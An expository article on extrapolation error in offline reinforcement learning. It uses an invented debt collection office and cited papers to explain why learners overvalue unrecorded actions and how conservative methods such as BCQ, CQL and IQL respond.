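# Extrapolation error when offline reinforcement learning trains policies on historical societal data

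## Learning a decision rule from a record of past decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and then acts again in the situation that follows. Over many rounds, it learns a rule for choosing actions that earns as much total reward as possible, which can mean giving up some reward now for more later.

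Offline reinforcement learning has the same aim, but the program cannot try actions out. It has to find a better decision rule using only a fixed record of people's past decisions and their results. Tax offices, lenders, hospitals and courts all hold such records. A record covers only the actions people took. To compare these with an action nobody took, the program has to extrapolate that action's value from other cases, and the error in that value is the extrapolation error. Often this is an ordinary statistical problem. But people leave some actions untried because they find them unacceptable, and a program that ranks actions by estimated reward cannot distinguish these from actions nobody thought of.

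### Learning with and without trial

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate three set-ups. In online learning, the current version of the decision rule collects the data used to train the next version. Off-policy learning also reuses data from older versions, but usually still collects new data. Offline learning uses a fixed set of data collected beforehand, and the rule is put into use only after training has ended. "Online" means only that the learner generates fresh experience; as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the term has nothing to do with speed. Most online learning happens inside simulators.

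Institutions accept the offline restriction because experiments on people are dangerous, expensive or impossible. Rawat's examples are a hospital that cannot randomise treatments to find the best dose, a central bank that cannot try out different interest rates, and a firm that has ten years of transaction logs and wants better prices without running experiments.

Restricting a program to a fixed record can cause more mistakes than one might expect. Suppose a record marks the right action in every situation it contains, and a program trained to copy those actions errs with probability ε in similar situations. Levine and colleagues restate a known result that, over H decisions, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to a situation unlike any in the record, where further mistakes follow. If the program can act while it learns,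 and somebody labels the right action in the situations it reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For a case with twelve monthly decisions, H²ε is twelve times Hε.

Copying past decisions is the easier version of the problem. The purpose of offline reinforcement learning is to do better than the people in the record, so the program has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently.

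### An invented debt collection office

Take a debt collection office. It is invented, and so are its debtors and all its figures. For ten years its staff have sent letters, made phone calls and ordered deductions from wages. They have never told a debtor's employer and neighbours about the debt. Nothing in the software prevents this: the function that sends notices accepts any address. (A wage deduction reaches the payroll department as a bare instruction to withhold a sum, with no reason given, so it does not count as telling.)

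The office's files are dated notes. To learn from them, an analyst cuts each file into rows, one per decision, with four entries: the state (the situation as the office recorded it), the action, the reward, and the next state. One short file might become this:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| owes 400, two months late, employed, no contact yet | letter | 0 | owes 400, three months late, employed, one letter |
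| owes 400, three months late, employed, one letter | phone call | 150 | owes 250, four months late, employed, one letter, one call |
| owes 250, four months late, employed, one letter, one call | wage deduction | 250 | debt paid, case closed |

New York State's tax department put a system of this kind into operation in 2009. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010), in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe its data as a set of episodes, each the sequence of states, actions, rewards and times for one case. They counted inaction as an action, which matters because leaving somebody alone for a month is also a decision with a result.

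The analyst chooses what to include in the state. In theory, it should contain everything from the past that helps predict what happens next, a requirement called the Markov property. The New York system used about 200 features of each taxpayer's history, according to *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012). Even 200 features will miss things. If a clerk in the invented office hears on the phone that a debtor is ill and therefore holds off, the illness affects both the action and the later payments, but the row doesn't record it. This is confounding, and it can distort the estimated value even of actions that the office took thousands of times.

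### From rows to values

Each row of the record, $(s, a, r, s')$, contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that $s'$ follows. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy could be to call everyone who is three months late, or to call seven in ten of them and write to the rest.

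Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that analysts often just choose, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three rewards in the table are worth 0 + 0.9 × 150 + 0.81 × 250 = 337.5 when the letter goes out. Economists interpret the discount factor as impatience. In reinforcement learning, it also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the sequence of decisions never ends.

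The action value, $Q$, is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then } \pi \,\right]$$

Tax collection shows why a decision rule should look past the immediate reward. New York law requires the state to file a warrant before it can levy a bank account or garnish wages, but the warrant itself brings in no money. As Miller and colleagues stress, a system that scored each step only by the money it brought in would have no reason to issue a warrant, and so would never be able to levy.

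Nobody has to add up whole futures to find these values. An action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, and the Bellman update (after the mathematician Richard Bellman) turns this into a procedure:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

The program sets every value to the immediate reward and then sweeps through the rows repeatedly. If we assume that the recorded actions are the only candidates, the letter in the table has a value of 0 after the first pass, the call 150 and the deduction 250. On the second pass, the call rises to 150 + 0.9 × 250 = 375 and the letter to 0.9 × 150 = 135. On the third, the letter reaches 0.9 × 375 = 337.5, which matches the direct sum. Each pass accounts for one more future decision. When the program has the true rewards and probabilities for every state and action, the values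 converge to those of the best possible policy, which takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

A record does not supply everything the update needs. The update takes a maximum over every action available in the next state, and in the invented office one of those actions is telling the employer and neighbours, which has no row in the record. The program still gets a value for that action. With hundreds of features, hardly any two cases are alike, so analysts fit a regression or a neural network rather than keep a table of values. The fitted model returns a value for any state and action, even if nothing like it ever happened.

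### What the staff did, and what they might have done

The behaviour policy, written $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the people in the record chose their actions, and usually nobody wrote it down. Miller and colleagues say New York used to route cases by crude formulas based on "the gut", such as sending business tax cases above a certain sum to field staff. The support of the behaviour policy in a given state is the set of actions with $\pi_\beta(a \mid s) > 0$. Telling the neighbours has zero probability in every state, so it is always outside the support.

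Coverage is a matter of degree. It describes how well the record samples the situations and actions that a new policy would visit, and one way to express it is the ratio

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)}$$

where $d$ is the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends on a state and action. A large ratio means that the new policy would rely heavily on something the record rarely shows. If the office has ordered wage deductions for debts under 50 only twice in ten years, those deductions are inside the support and very poorly covered. An empty cell in the data cannot settle which of the two problems is present, because an action with a tiny probability and an action with none can leave the same blank.

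Rawat uses a very small example to show the effect of a combination of state and action missing from the data. A manager runs a bus engine with low or high mileage and can keep it or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 per period, with an even chance that it moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and replacement costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy replaces the engine once mileage is high, which is worth 4.31, compared with 4.08 for keeping it. Replacing a high-mileage engine takes up 4.2 percent of the behaviour policy's discounted time, compared with 31 percent under the best policy. However, the learner's data contained no examples of this combination and forty rows for each of the other three.

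Rawat then ran fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the Bellman update on a fixed record and uses regression to estimate the values. The action missing from the record got a value of exactly 0 because a technical setting pulls any coefficient without data to zero. Keeping the worn engine got a value of 2.00, so the learned policy would run it forever. The error also affected keeping a low-mileage engine, an action with plenty of data. Its value was 3.45 instead of 5.34, because that engine will eventually be worn and the update carries the later error back. The default of 0 made a good action look bad, but a different default could have made a bad action look good, which is more dangerous because the maximum selects the action with the highest estimated value.

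### The reward column

The reward is an input to the mathematics, so somebody has to choose it. The natural choice for the invented office is money collected, because the accounts already contain it. The accounts do not record whether a debtor went without medicine to pay, lost a job, or stopped leaving the house. If a clerk did tell the neighbours, and the debtor paid all 400 the next morning to make it stop, that row would have the highest reward in the file.

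New York's designers also used dollars collected as the reward, with the option of reflecting other measures of compliance. Small differences in how a reward is defined can reverse the ranking of policies. In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of debt collection and compared four policies under two rewards that both sound like "money recovered". The first, a score, is the balance of each recovered loan minus the discount offered at the first decision. The second is the cash actually paid. In one simulated condition, a policy of sending someone to the debtor's door came last under the score, at 263.5 dollars per decision against 305.4 for the best policy. Under cash it came first, at 222.0 against about 206 for each of the others. Much of the reversal occurs because the score subtracts a policy's opening discount even when the debtor pays later under a different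 offer, and the door-to-door policy opens with a generous discount.

Neither reward includes the cost of the visit or its effect on the person who opened the door. *DECODE* (Prado, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), a later simulator with some of the same borrower traits, does subtract contact costs, but these are costs to the creditor only. *Everyone is unique* (2026), on software that negotiates with debtors, goes further by including the respect and empathy in the collector's language in the reward. A reward can therefore include more of these factors if someone decides to measure and weight them.

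Human collectors consider more than the sum recovered. *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (2021) notes that experienced collectors consider a debtor's circumstances and the government's service policies and constraints alongside business objectives. Some of that judgement is reflected in the record of what staff did and did not do, but none of it is in the reward column, which the program maximises.

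The invented office therefore faces two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how wrong the estimated value is for an action missing from the record, such as telling the employer and neighbours. The second is whether the policy that results from correcting that value is acceptable, meaning that it follows the norms of debt collection, the shared standards of conduct, written or not. An accurate estimate doesn't settle the second question, because it might show that telling the neighbours brings in more money than anything the office has tried.

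## Why a learner overvalues actions missing from the record

The invented office has never told an employer or a neighbour about a debt, but its program still estimates the value of doing so. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the error in such estimates "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, and noted that it is not inherently biased upward or downward. The upward bias arises because the program takes the highest estimate, uses it to value earlier decisions, and gets no new data that could prove it wrong.

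### The record allows any value

Suppose the analyst ranks the office's actions by severity: 1 for a letter, 2 for a phone call, 3 for a wage deduction and 4 for telling the employer and neighbours. The return is the discounted total that the office goes on to collect from a case. For one group of debtors, staff have taken only the first three actions, with average returns of 20, 35 and 50. These points lie on the line 5 + 15x, where x is severity, which gives 65 at severity 4.

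Nothing in the record favours 65 over any other number. Take the curve

$$Q(x) = 5 + 15x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

The last term is zero at severities 1, 2 and 3, so the curve passes through all three recorded points for any value of $c$. At severity 4 the curve equals $65 + 6c$. The analyst gets 65 by choosing a straight line, which sets $c$ to 0, but the untried action would be worth 5 if $c = -10$ and 125 if $c = 10$. Another ten years of records on letters, calls and deductions would make the estimates of 20, 35 and 50 more precise, but would not constrain $c$.

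If the program instead keeps its values in a table, it never updates the value of an action that has no rows in the record. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard method that applies the Bellman update row by row, then solves a slightly different problem from the real one. In that problem, transitions follow the frequencies in the record, and any missing action ends the case at once with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Telling the neighbours is therefore worth whatever value the analyst first entered for it, whether 0 or 1,000.

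Neural networks behave more like the line. Many of them are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that such networks tend to become straight lines outside the data, so a value that is rising at the edge of the record keeps rising beyond it. The problem is worse for actions outside the range of the recorded ones than for actions between them. A visit in person, at a severity of perhaps 2.5, has recorded actions on both sides to constrain its estimate, while an action at severity 4 has them on only one side. Actions that people avoid because they are too harsh will often be outside the recorded range too.

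### Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates

The program picks the action with the highest estimated value, which by itself creates a bias, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always chooses this way should expect to get less than the estimate.

The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

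$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages at least zero. The errors need not be independent or follow any particular distribution.

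The size of the bias depends on the number of options, the gaps between their true values and the correlation between their errors. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value by 0.56s on average for two options, 1.16s for five and 1.54s for ten. Equal true values are the worst case. With two options whose true values lie two standard deviations apart, the average excess falls from 0.56s to about 0.21s, because the better option usually has the higher estimate anyway. Correlated errors also shrink the bias. If the office overestimates everyone's income, all its estimates rise together, so the errors differ less between options and picking the highest estimate adds less bias.

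These figures assume that every estimate is equally uncertain, but uncertainty varies widely in a record with gaps. Suppose four actions have the same true value. The estimates for three common actions each have a standard deviation of 1, while the estimate for the fourth, which is missing from the record, has a standard deviation of 10. The missing action gets the highest estimate about 47 percent of the time, and when it does, that estimate is too high by 8.5 on average. One badly estimated action therefore causes more overestimation than several extra options with small errors.

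Something similar happens in simulated robots. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* reports a test on four standard datasets, in which the recorded actions averaged between 62 and 84 percent of the largest possible size. The actions with the highest estimated value averaged between 95 and 99 percent. Training had used only recorded actions, with no maximum in the updates, so a single maximisation at the end was enough to push the chosen actions close to the maximum size.

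A single missing value can still be too low. In Rawat's example, the estimated value of replacing the worn engine was 0 instead of 4.31. Only one value was missing and it was set to a fixed default, so there was no chance overestimate for the maximum to select. The theorem about unbiased estimates doesn't apply either, because a default of 0 was certain to be too low in that problem.

The example also shows that errors from the default value are limited on the low side but not on the high side. The estimated value of a worn engine fell to 2.00, which is what the manager earns by keeping it forever. A lower default could not have reduced it further, because the program takes the maximum over all actions, including the recorded one. If the default had been 10, the program would have valued both worn and good engines at 10, compared with true values of 4.31 and 5.34. It would then have chosen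 the right policy, because replacing a worn engine happens to be correct. An inflated value can therefore lead to a good decision, so a good decision is not evidence that the values behind it are sound.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

For the debtor whose estimates are 20, 35, 50 and 65, reaching this situation is worth 50 if the wage deduction is the best action, but the Bellman update uses 65. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of an earlier phone call that leads here is therefore overestimated by 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, and the value of the letter before the call by 12.15. This happens even if the office has made thousands of calls.

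The figure of 13.5 compares the estimate with the best the office could do. The shortfall is larger if the office acts on the estimate. Suppose telling the neighbours actually brings in 30, because debtors lose their jobs or move away. The program's estimate was 65, so its value for the call is too high by 0.9 × 35 = 31.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact equation for this in the case of a table. Write $\epsilon$ for the true value of an action under a policy minus the value computed from the record, $\hat Q$ for the computed value, and $\hat T$ for the transition frequencies in the record. Then

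$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon(s,a) = {}& \sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')\Big) \\ & + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a')\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the error that arises at the current step because the record misstates what tends to follow the action. The second line is the error that arrives from later steps. For a phone call with abundant data, the first line is close to zero, and nearly all the error comes from the future. (An overestimate makes $\epsilon$ negative.)

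When several decisions in a row have an overvalued option, the errors add up. If taking the maximum adds an error of 15 at each of twelve monthly decisions, the learner overestimates the starting situation's value by 15 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹¹), or about 108. As the number of decisions grows, the total approaches 150, ten times the error from a single decision.

The error can change the choice between ordinary, recorded actions. Say an instalment plan closes the case and is worth 50, while a phone call is worth 45. After the error spreads to the call's value, the call appears to be worth 58.5. The program will now choose the call, because calling keeps the case open until telling the neighbours looks profitable. If a supervisor then blocks the notice to the neighbours, the program will still make calls where it should have offered instalments. To remove the error from the earlier values, the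 analyst also has to exclude the notice from the maximum during training.

### Why the error lasts

In online learning, the program tends to correct its overestimates because it tries the action that looks best, receives the actual reward and lowers its estimate. Some online methods deliberately inflate the value of unfamiliar actions so that the program will explore them. But for the invented office, this correction would require telling some debtors' neighbours about the debts and observing what happened.

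An offline program cannot try a missing action to correct its estimate. More records from the same staff do not help, because the staff still never take the action. Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect by training two programs at the same time on identical data. Only one of them chose the actions that produced the data, and the other did worse in every trial.

With neural networks, the error can also reinforce itself. A network gives similar values to similar inputs, so raising the value of a phone call may also raise the value of telling the neighbours, which the next update then uses to raise the value of the phone call again. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, prove that this loop can make the values grow without limit under ordinary training methods. This doesn't always happen, but no row in the record would prevent it.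 New methods still commonly start from this problem. For example, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again attributes a policy's drift towards wrongly high values to accumulated errors on unseen actions.

### Three causes in the data

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes. The most obvious is a complete gap in the record, which they call absent data. If the record holds nothing similar to an action, the estimate of its value can be arbitrarily bad. The size of the error depends on the amount of similar data and on how well the model fits.

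Model bias arises when the record contains the action, but too rarely to show the real odds. For example, the office made only two wage deductions for debts under 50. If both debtors paid in full, the chance of full payment estimated from the record would be 100 percent. The real chance might be 60 percent, since both debtors would then still pay in full 36 percent of the time. Model bias occurs only when outcomes are partly random, because if a deduction always had the same result in the same situation, one row would be enough to learn it.

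Training mismatch can occur even with plenty of data. A model with limited flexibility can't fit every row exactly, and standard training gives each row the same weight. If nine in ten rows are letters, the model will fit letters better than wage deductions. A new policy that mostly uses deductions then relies on the model's least accurate estimates. The analyst can give the deduction rows more weight, but this doesn't help with actions that have no rows.

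These causes need different fixes. More years of similar records would reduce model bias, and a more flexible model or better weighting would reduce training mismatch. Neither would give the office evidence about an action its staff would never take.

### When even a very good record is too small

Two mathematical results show that a large archive and well-chosen features do not guarantee accurate estimates, whatever algorithm the analyst uses.

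Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, make generous assumptions. The learner knows d features of every situation and action, the action values of every policy are exact weighted sums of those features, and the record covers the features as evenly as any record could. For a single decision, ordinary regression recovers the values with a modest amount of data. For H decisions in a row, however, some problems require every algorithm to use at least on the order of (d/2)^H rows to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error. With 20 features and twelve monthly decisions, that is a trillion rows, before constant factors.

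Small errors can multiply at each step back through the sequence, which also makes it harder to find a good policy. For example, if the learner must choose at the start between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering one of these hard problems, it needs a decent estimate of what the hard problem is worth to choose well.

The hard problems in this proof are small, with two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H. A record that sampled every state and action often enough would solve them, so even coverage of the features is a weaker property than it sounds. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked what happens if the learner gets the best record that anyone could design in advance. Each row in this record even reveals the exact reward and the exact transition probabilities. There are still problems, with values linear in d features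 and no final step, in which the number of different state-action pairs the learner needs grows roughly as

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps that still carry significant weight after discounting. It is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The bound by Wang and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Zanette's grows exponentially with the number of features but, when that number is fixed, only as a power of the effective horizon. For 21 features, Zanette's more explicit formula gives about 1,200 pairs at a discount factor of 0.9, which many archives would exceed, but more than ten trillion at 0.99.

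One of Zanette's constructions resembles the office's problem. The learner can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or choose from a continuous range of other actions. Nearly all of these give no reward, but those in one tiny region may. A record designed in advance will almost certainly miss that region, so the data look the same whether or not the reward exists. An online learner can solve the problem with d + 1 policies, because it can use the transitions it observes to locate the region and then test an action there. An offline learner may be able to work out where the missing information is, but it cannot collect it.

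Both results concern worst cases. They prove that hard problems exist, not that debt collection is one of them, and they set limits on accuracy without predicting that the errors will be too high. Zanette attributes the difficulty to bootstrapping, which means calculating one value from other values that are themselves unknown, rather than to extrapolation. Every observed reward and transition is exact, so they contain no error to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues find that a learner can avoid the difficulty if the new policy stays close to the one that produced the record, or if the features satisfy stronger conditions than being able to express the right values. An analyst can partly check how close the policies are, but will find it hard to verify the conditions on the features from the record.

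### Estimation error and omitted cost

Even an exact estimate of the money would leave out the staff's reasons for never telling the neighbours. A short calculation separates this fault from the estimation error. Let $r$ be the money collected, and let $c$ be the harm that the reward column leaves out, in the same units. For any fixed policy, the values of rewards and costs add up, so

$$\hat Q_r - Q_{r-c} = \underbrace{(\hat Q_r - Q_r)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{Q_c}_{\text{omitted cost}}$$

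The left-hand side is the gap between the value the program calculates and the value the office would assign if it counted everything. Better data and methods shrink the estimation error but not the omitted cost, because no row in the data records it.

The table applies this to the estimate of 65, with an omitted cost of 60 for telling the neighbours. The wage deduction is worth 50 and, for simplicity, has no omitted cost.

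| True money from telling the neighbours | Estimation error | Value after subtracting the omitted cost | Choice once the money estimate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 too high | −30 | wage deduction |
| 80 | 15 too low | 20 | telling the neighbours |

Before any correction, the program makes the same choice in both cases. With a true figure of 30, better estimation leads it to drop the action, but only because the action doesn't pay. If it began to pay, say because debtors became more afraid of losing their jobs, the program would return to it. With a true figure of 80, better estimation raises the value from 65 to 80 and strengthens the case for an action the staff rejected. An audit that compared the money predicted with the money collected would find nothing wrong.

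Pricing the harm at 60 is a simplification. Some staff may think that no sum would justify exposing a debtor to the neighbours, in which case the action should be prohibited rather than priced. Confounding, as with the debtor's unrecorded illness, is an estimation problem because it makes the money estimate wrong.

Bail decisions involve both missing outcomes and the choice of what goes into the reward. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions about which defendants to release before trial. The data come from those decisions, so they show crimes only by people whom a judge released, and researchers have to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. They also have to decide what should count besides crime, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's job or family. The working-paper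 version lists "specifying the scope of payoff functions" and "constructing unbiased decision counterfactuals" as separate requirements.

Conservative methods lower the value of poorly covered actions, which could keep the office's program away from the neighbours in both rows of the table. But that protection depends on the gap in the record, and it would weaken if a few clerks broke the norm and their debtors paid.

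## How conservative methods work and what is proved about them

A conservative method either excludes poorly covered actions from the maximum or lowers their values until none of them has the highest value. Both approaches depend heavily on how the analyst measures coverage, because a fitted model can give a small positive probability or a small margin of error even to an action that was never tried.

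The examples in this section use 1,000 past cases from the group of debtors in the previous section. Staff sent a letter in 600 of them, phoned in 300 and ordered a wage deduction in 100. The averages for these actions are still 20, 35 and 50, and the straight line still predicts 65 for the untried notice to the employer and neighbours. To keep the arithmetic short, each case is a single decision unless stated otherwise.

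The most conservative method is plain imitation, which ignores the reward column and copies how often the staff chose each action. It sends letters in 60 percent of cases, makes calls in 30 percent, orders deductions in 10 percent and never issues notices. It collects 27.5 per case, as the staff did. If the averages are right, ordering a deduction every time would collect 50 per case. Each method below has a setting that moves the policy between copying the staff and choosing the action with the highest estimate.

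### Restricting the choice to likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same paper that named extrapolation error. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) is the ordinary Bellman update with one change. The maximum runs only over actions that the record $D$ contains for the next state:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in D} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

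The data have no row for the notice, so its value of 65 never enters the update. The update for a phone call that leads to this situation uses the deduction's value of 50 instead, and the overestimate of 13.5 described in the previous section disappears.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best policy that uses only recorded combinations of state and action, and that this policy does at least as well as the staff from any recorded state. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, and that the record is coherent, meaning that every state a case moved into also has a row of its own, unless the case ended there. Complete case files are coherent, but in debt collection the same action can have different results in the same state. The two deductions for debts under 50, both paid in full, are in the record, so the restricted maximum still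 includes them with a payment rate of 100 percent.

Taken literally, the rule also leaves little room for improvement. Because hardly any two cases are alike, the only recorded choice is usually to repeat what the clerk did. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, therefore fit a model $G(a \mid s)$ of the choices in the record and admit an action only if

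$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau$$

In the example the ratio is 1 for a letter, 0.5 for a call and 0.17 for a deduction. A threshold $\tau$ of 0.1 admits all three, and the policy orders a deduction. A threshold of 0.3 admits only the letter and the call, and the policy chooses the call. At $\tau = 1$ the method imitates the record, and at $\tau = 0$ it is ordinary Q-learning. A threshold of 0 usually admits even the notice. The staff never sent one, so its true ratio is 0, but a neural network that predicts the staff's choices usually gives every action some probability. If it gives the notice 0.0006, the estimated ratio is 0.001, which is above the threshold.

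The original version for continuous actions has a similar weakness. It draws several candidate actions from a model of the record, shifts each by up to a set amount, and picks the one with the highest value. If severity were a continuous scale and the maximum shift were 0.5, a wage deduction at severity 3 could become an action at severity 3.5 that no clerk had ever taken.

Ideally, these rules would enforce a support constraint, which lets a policy choose freely among actions with $\pi_\beta(a \mid s) > 0$ and gives all others zero probability. Nobody knows $\pi_\beta$ exactly, so each method replaces this constraint with one it can calculate. BEAR limits a statistical distance between the new policy and a model of the recorded actions. SPIBB keeps the staff's own probability for any action with too few rows and gives the remaining probability to the best well-sampled action. Both treat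 rare actions differently from BCQ. For example, if clerks had sent notices in one case per thousand, SPIBB would keep sending them at that rate, while BCQ with a threshold of 0.1 would stop.

### Penalising values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available and change the values instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) looks for the values that minimise

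$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

Here $y$ is the target from the Bellman update, $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives how often the staff took each action in the record, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that the analyst chooses, normally the policy under training. The squared error on the right is the usual term that fits the data. The first term of the penalty lowers the values of actions that are more likely under the new policy, and the second raises the values of actions the staff took more often. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

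For an action with rows in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha \left( \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1 \right)$$

so an action loses value if the new policy takes it more often than the staff did, and gains value if the new policy takes it less often. Suppose the new policy sends letters in 30 percent of cases, phones in 30 percent and orders deductions in 40 percent, with $\alpha = 2$.

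| | Share in the record | Share in the new policy | Average collected | Value with the first term only | Value with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 60% | 30% | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Phone call | 30% | 30% | 35 | 33 | 35 |
| Wage deduction | 10% | 40% | 50 | 42 | 44 |
| The new policy as a whole | | | 36.5 | 32.4 | 34.4 |

With both terms, the letter's value is 21, which is above its true 20. The value of the whole policy is 34.4, which is below its true 36.5. This is the guarantee in miniature. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\mu$ equals the policy and $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability

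$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] \le V^{\pi}(s)$$

in every recorded state, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the true expected return of the policy from that state. The inequality covers the policy's average and not each action. The first term alone does give a lower bound for every action, as the table shows, but a looser one for the policy. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the record grows, because part of its job is to outweigh sampling error. When the policy keeps changing during training, the proof also requires it to change slowly.

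The gap between 34.4 and 36.5 measures how far the policy has moved from the staff's behaviour. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this gap is proportional to the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, and is zero when the policy copies the staff.

The formula for $Q$ divides by zero for the notice, which has no rows in the record. The squared error therefore puts no limit on the notice's value, and in a table any weight that $\mu$ gives the notice drives that value down forever. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their derivation by assuming that every action has a positive frequency in the record, so the simple form of the theorem covers only actions that somebody has tried. Their experiments use a version in which $\mu$ weights each action by the exponential of its current value.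 At the starting values of 20, 35, 50 and 65, the notice gets about three million times the weight of the deduction, so nearly all the downward push falls on the notice until its value is no longer the highest.

A second result is that, with high probability, the return of the CQL policy is at least that of the staff minus an amount $\zeta$. This amount is a sampling error minus the policy's improvement over the staff within the record. With enough data, $\zeta$ can be negative, and then the policy is better than the staff.

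### Learning only from recorded actions

BCQ depends on a model of the staff, and CQL has to evaluate unseen actions in order to push them down. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid both while learning the values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never computes a value for an action that is missing from the record. It replaces the maximum with a state value $V(s)$, which it fits to the recorded actions by minimising a lopsided squared error:

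$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\, \big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}(u < 0)\big|\, u^2 \Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\kappa = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally, and $V$ is the ordinary average. At $\kappa = 0.9$, an action worth more than $V$ counts nine times as heavily as one worth less, which pulls $V$ up towards the better actions. This $V$ is called an expectile. For the 1,000 cases, $V$ is 27.5 at $\kappa = 0.5$, 31.4 at 0.7, 37.5 at 0.9 and 47.9 at 0.99. $V$ cannot exceed 50, whatever the straight line predicts for the notice, because the average includes no rows for the notice.

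The action values then follow from an update without a maximum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

The separate $V$ keeps luck from being mistaken for a good choice. Some debtor will have inherited money the day after receiving a letter, and a high expectile of the raw outcomes would let that windfall make letters look excellent. Fitting $Q$ by ordinary averaging first averages the windfall with the outcomes of all the other letters, and the expectile is then taken over actions only.

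Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best action within the support of the behaviour policy. The proof assumes exact values, with no sampling error and no limit on what the model can represent. With finite data, a high $\kappa$ makes fitting harder and gives more weight to recorded actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

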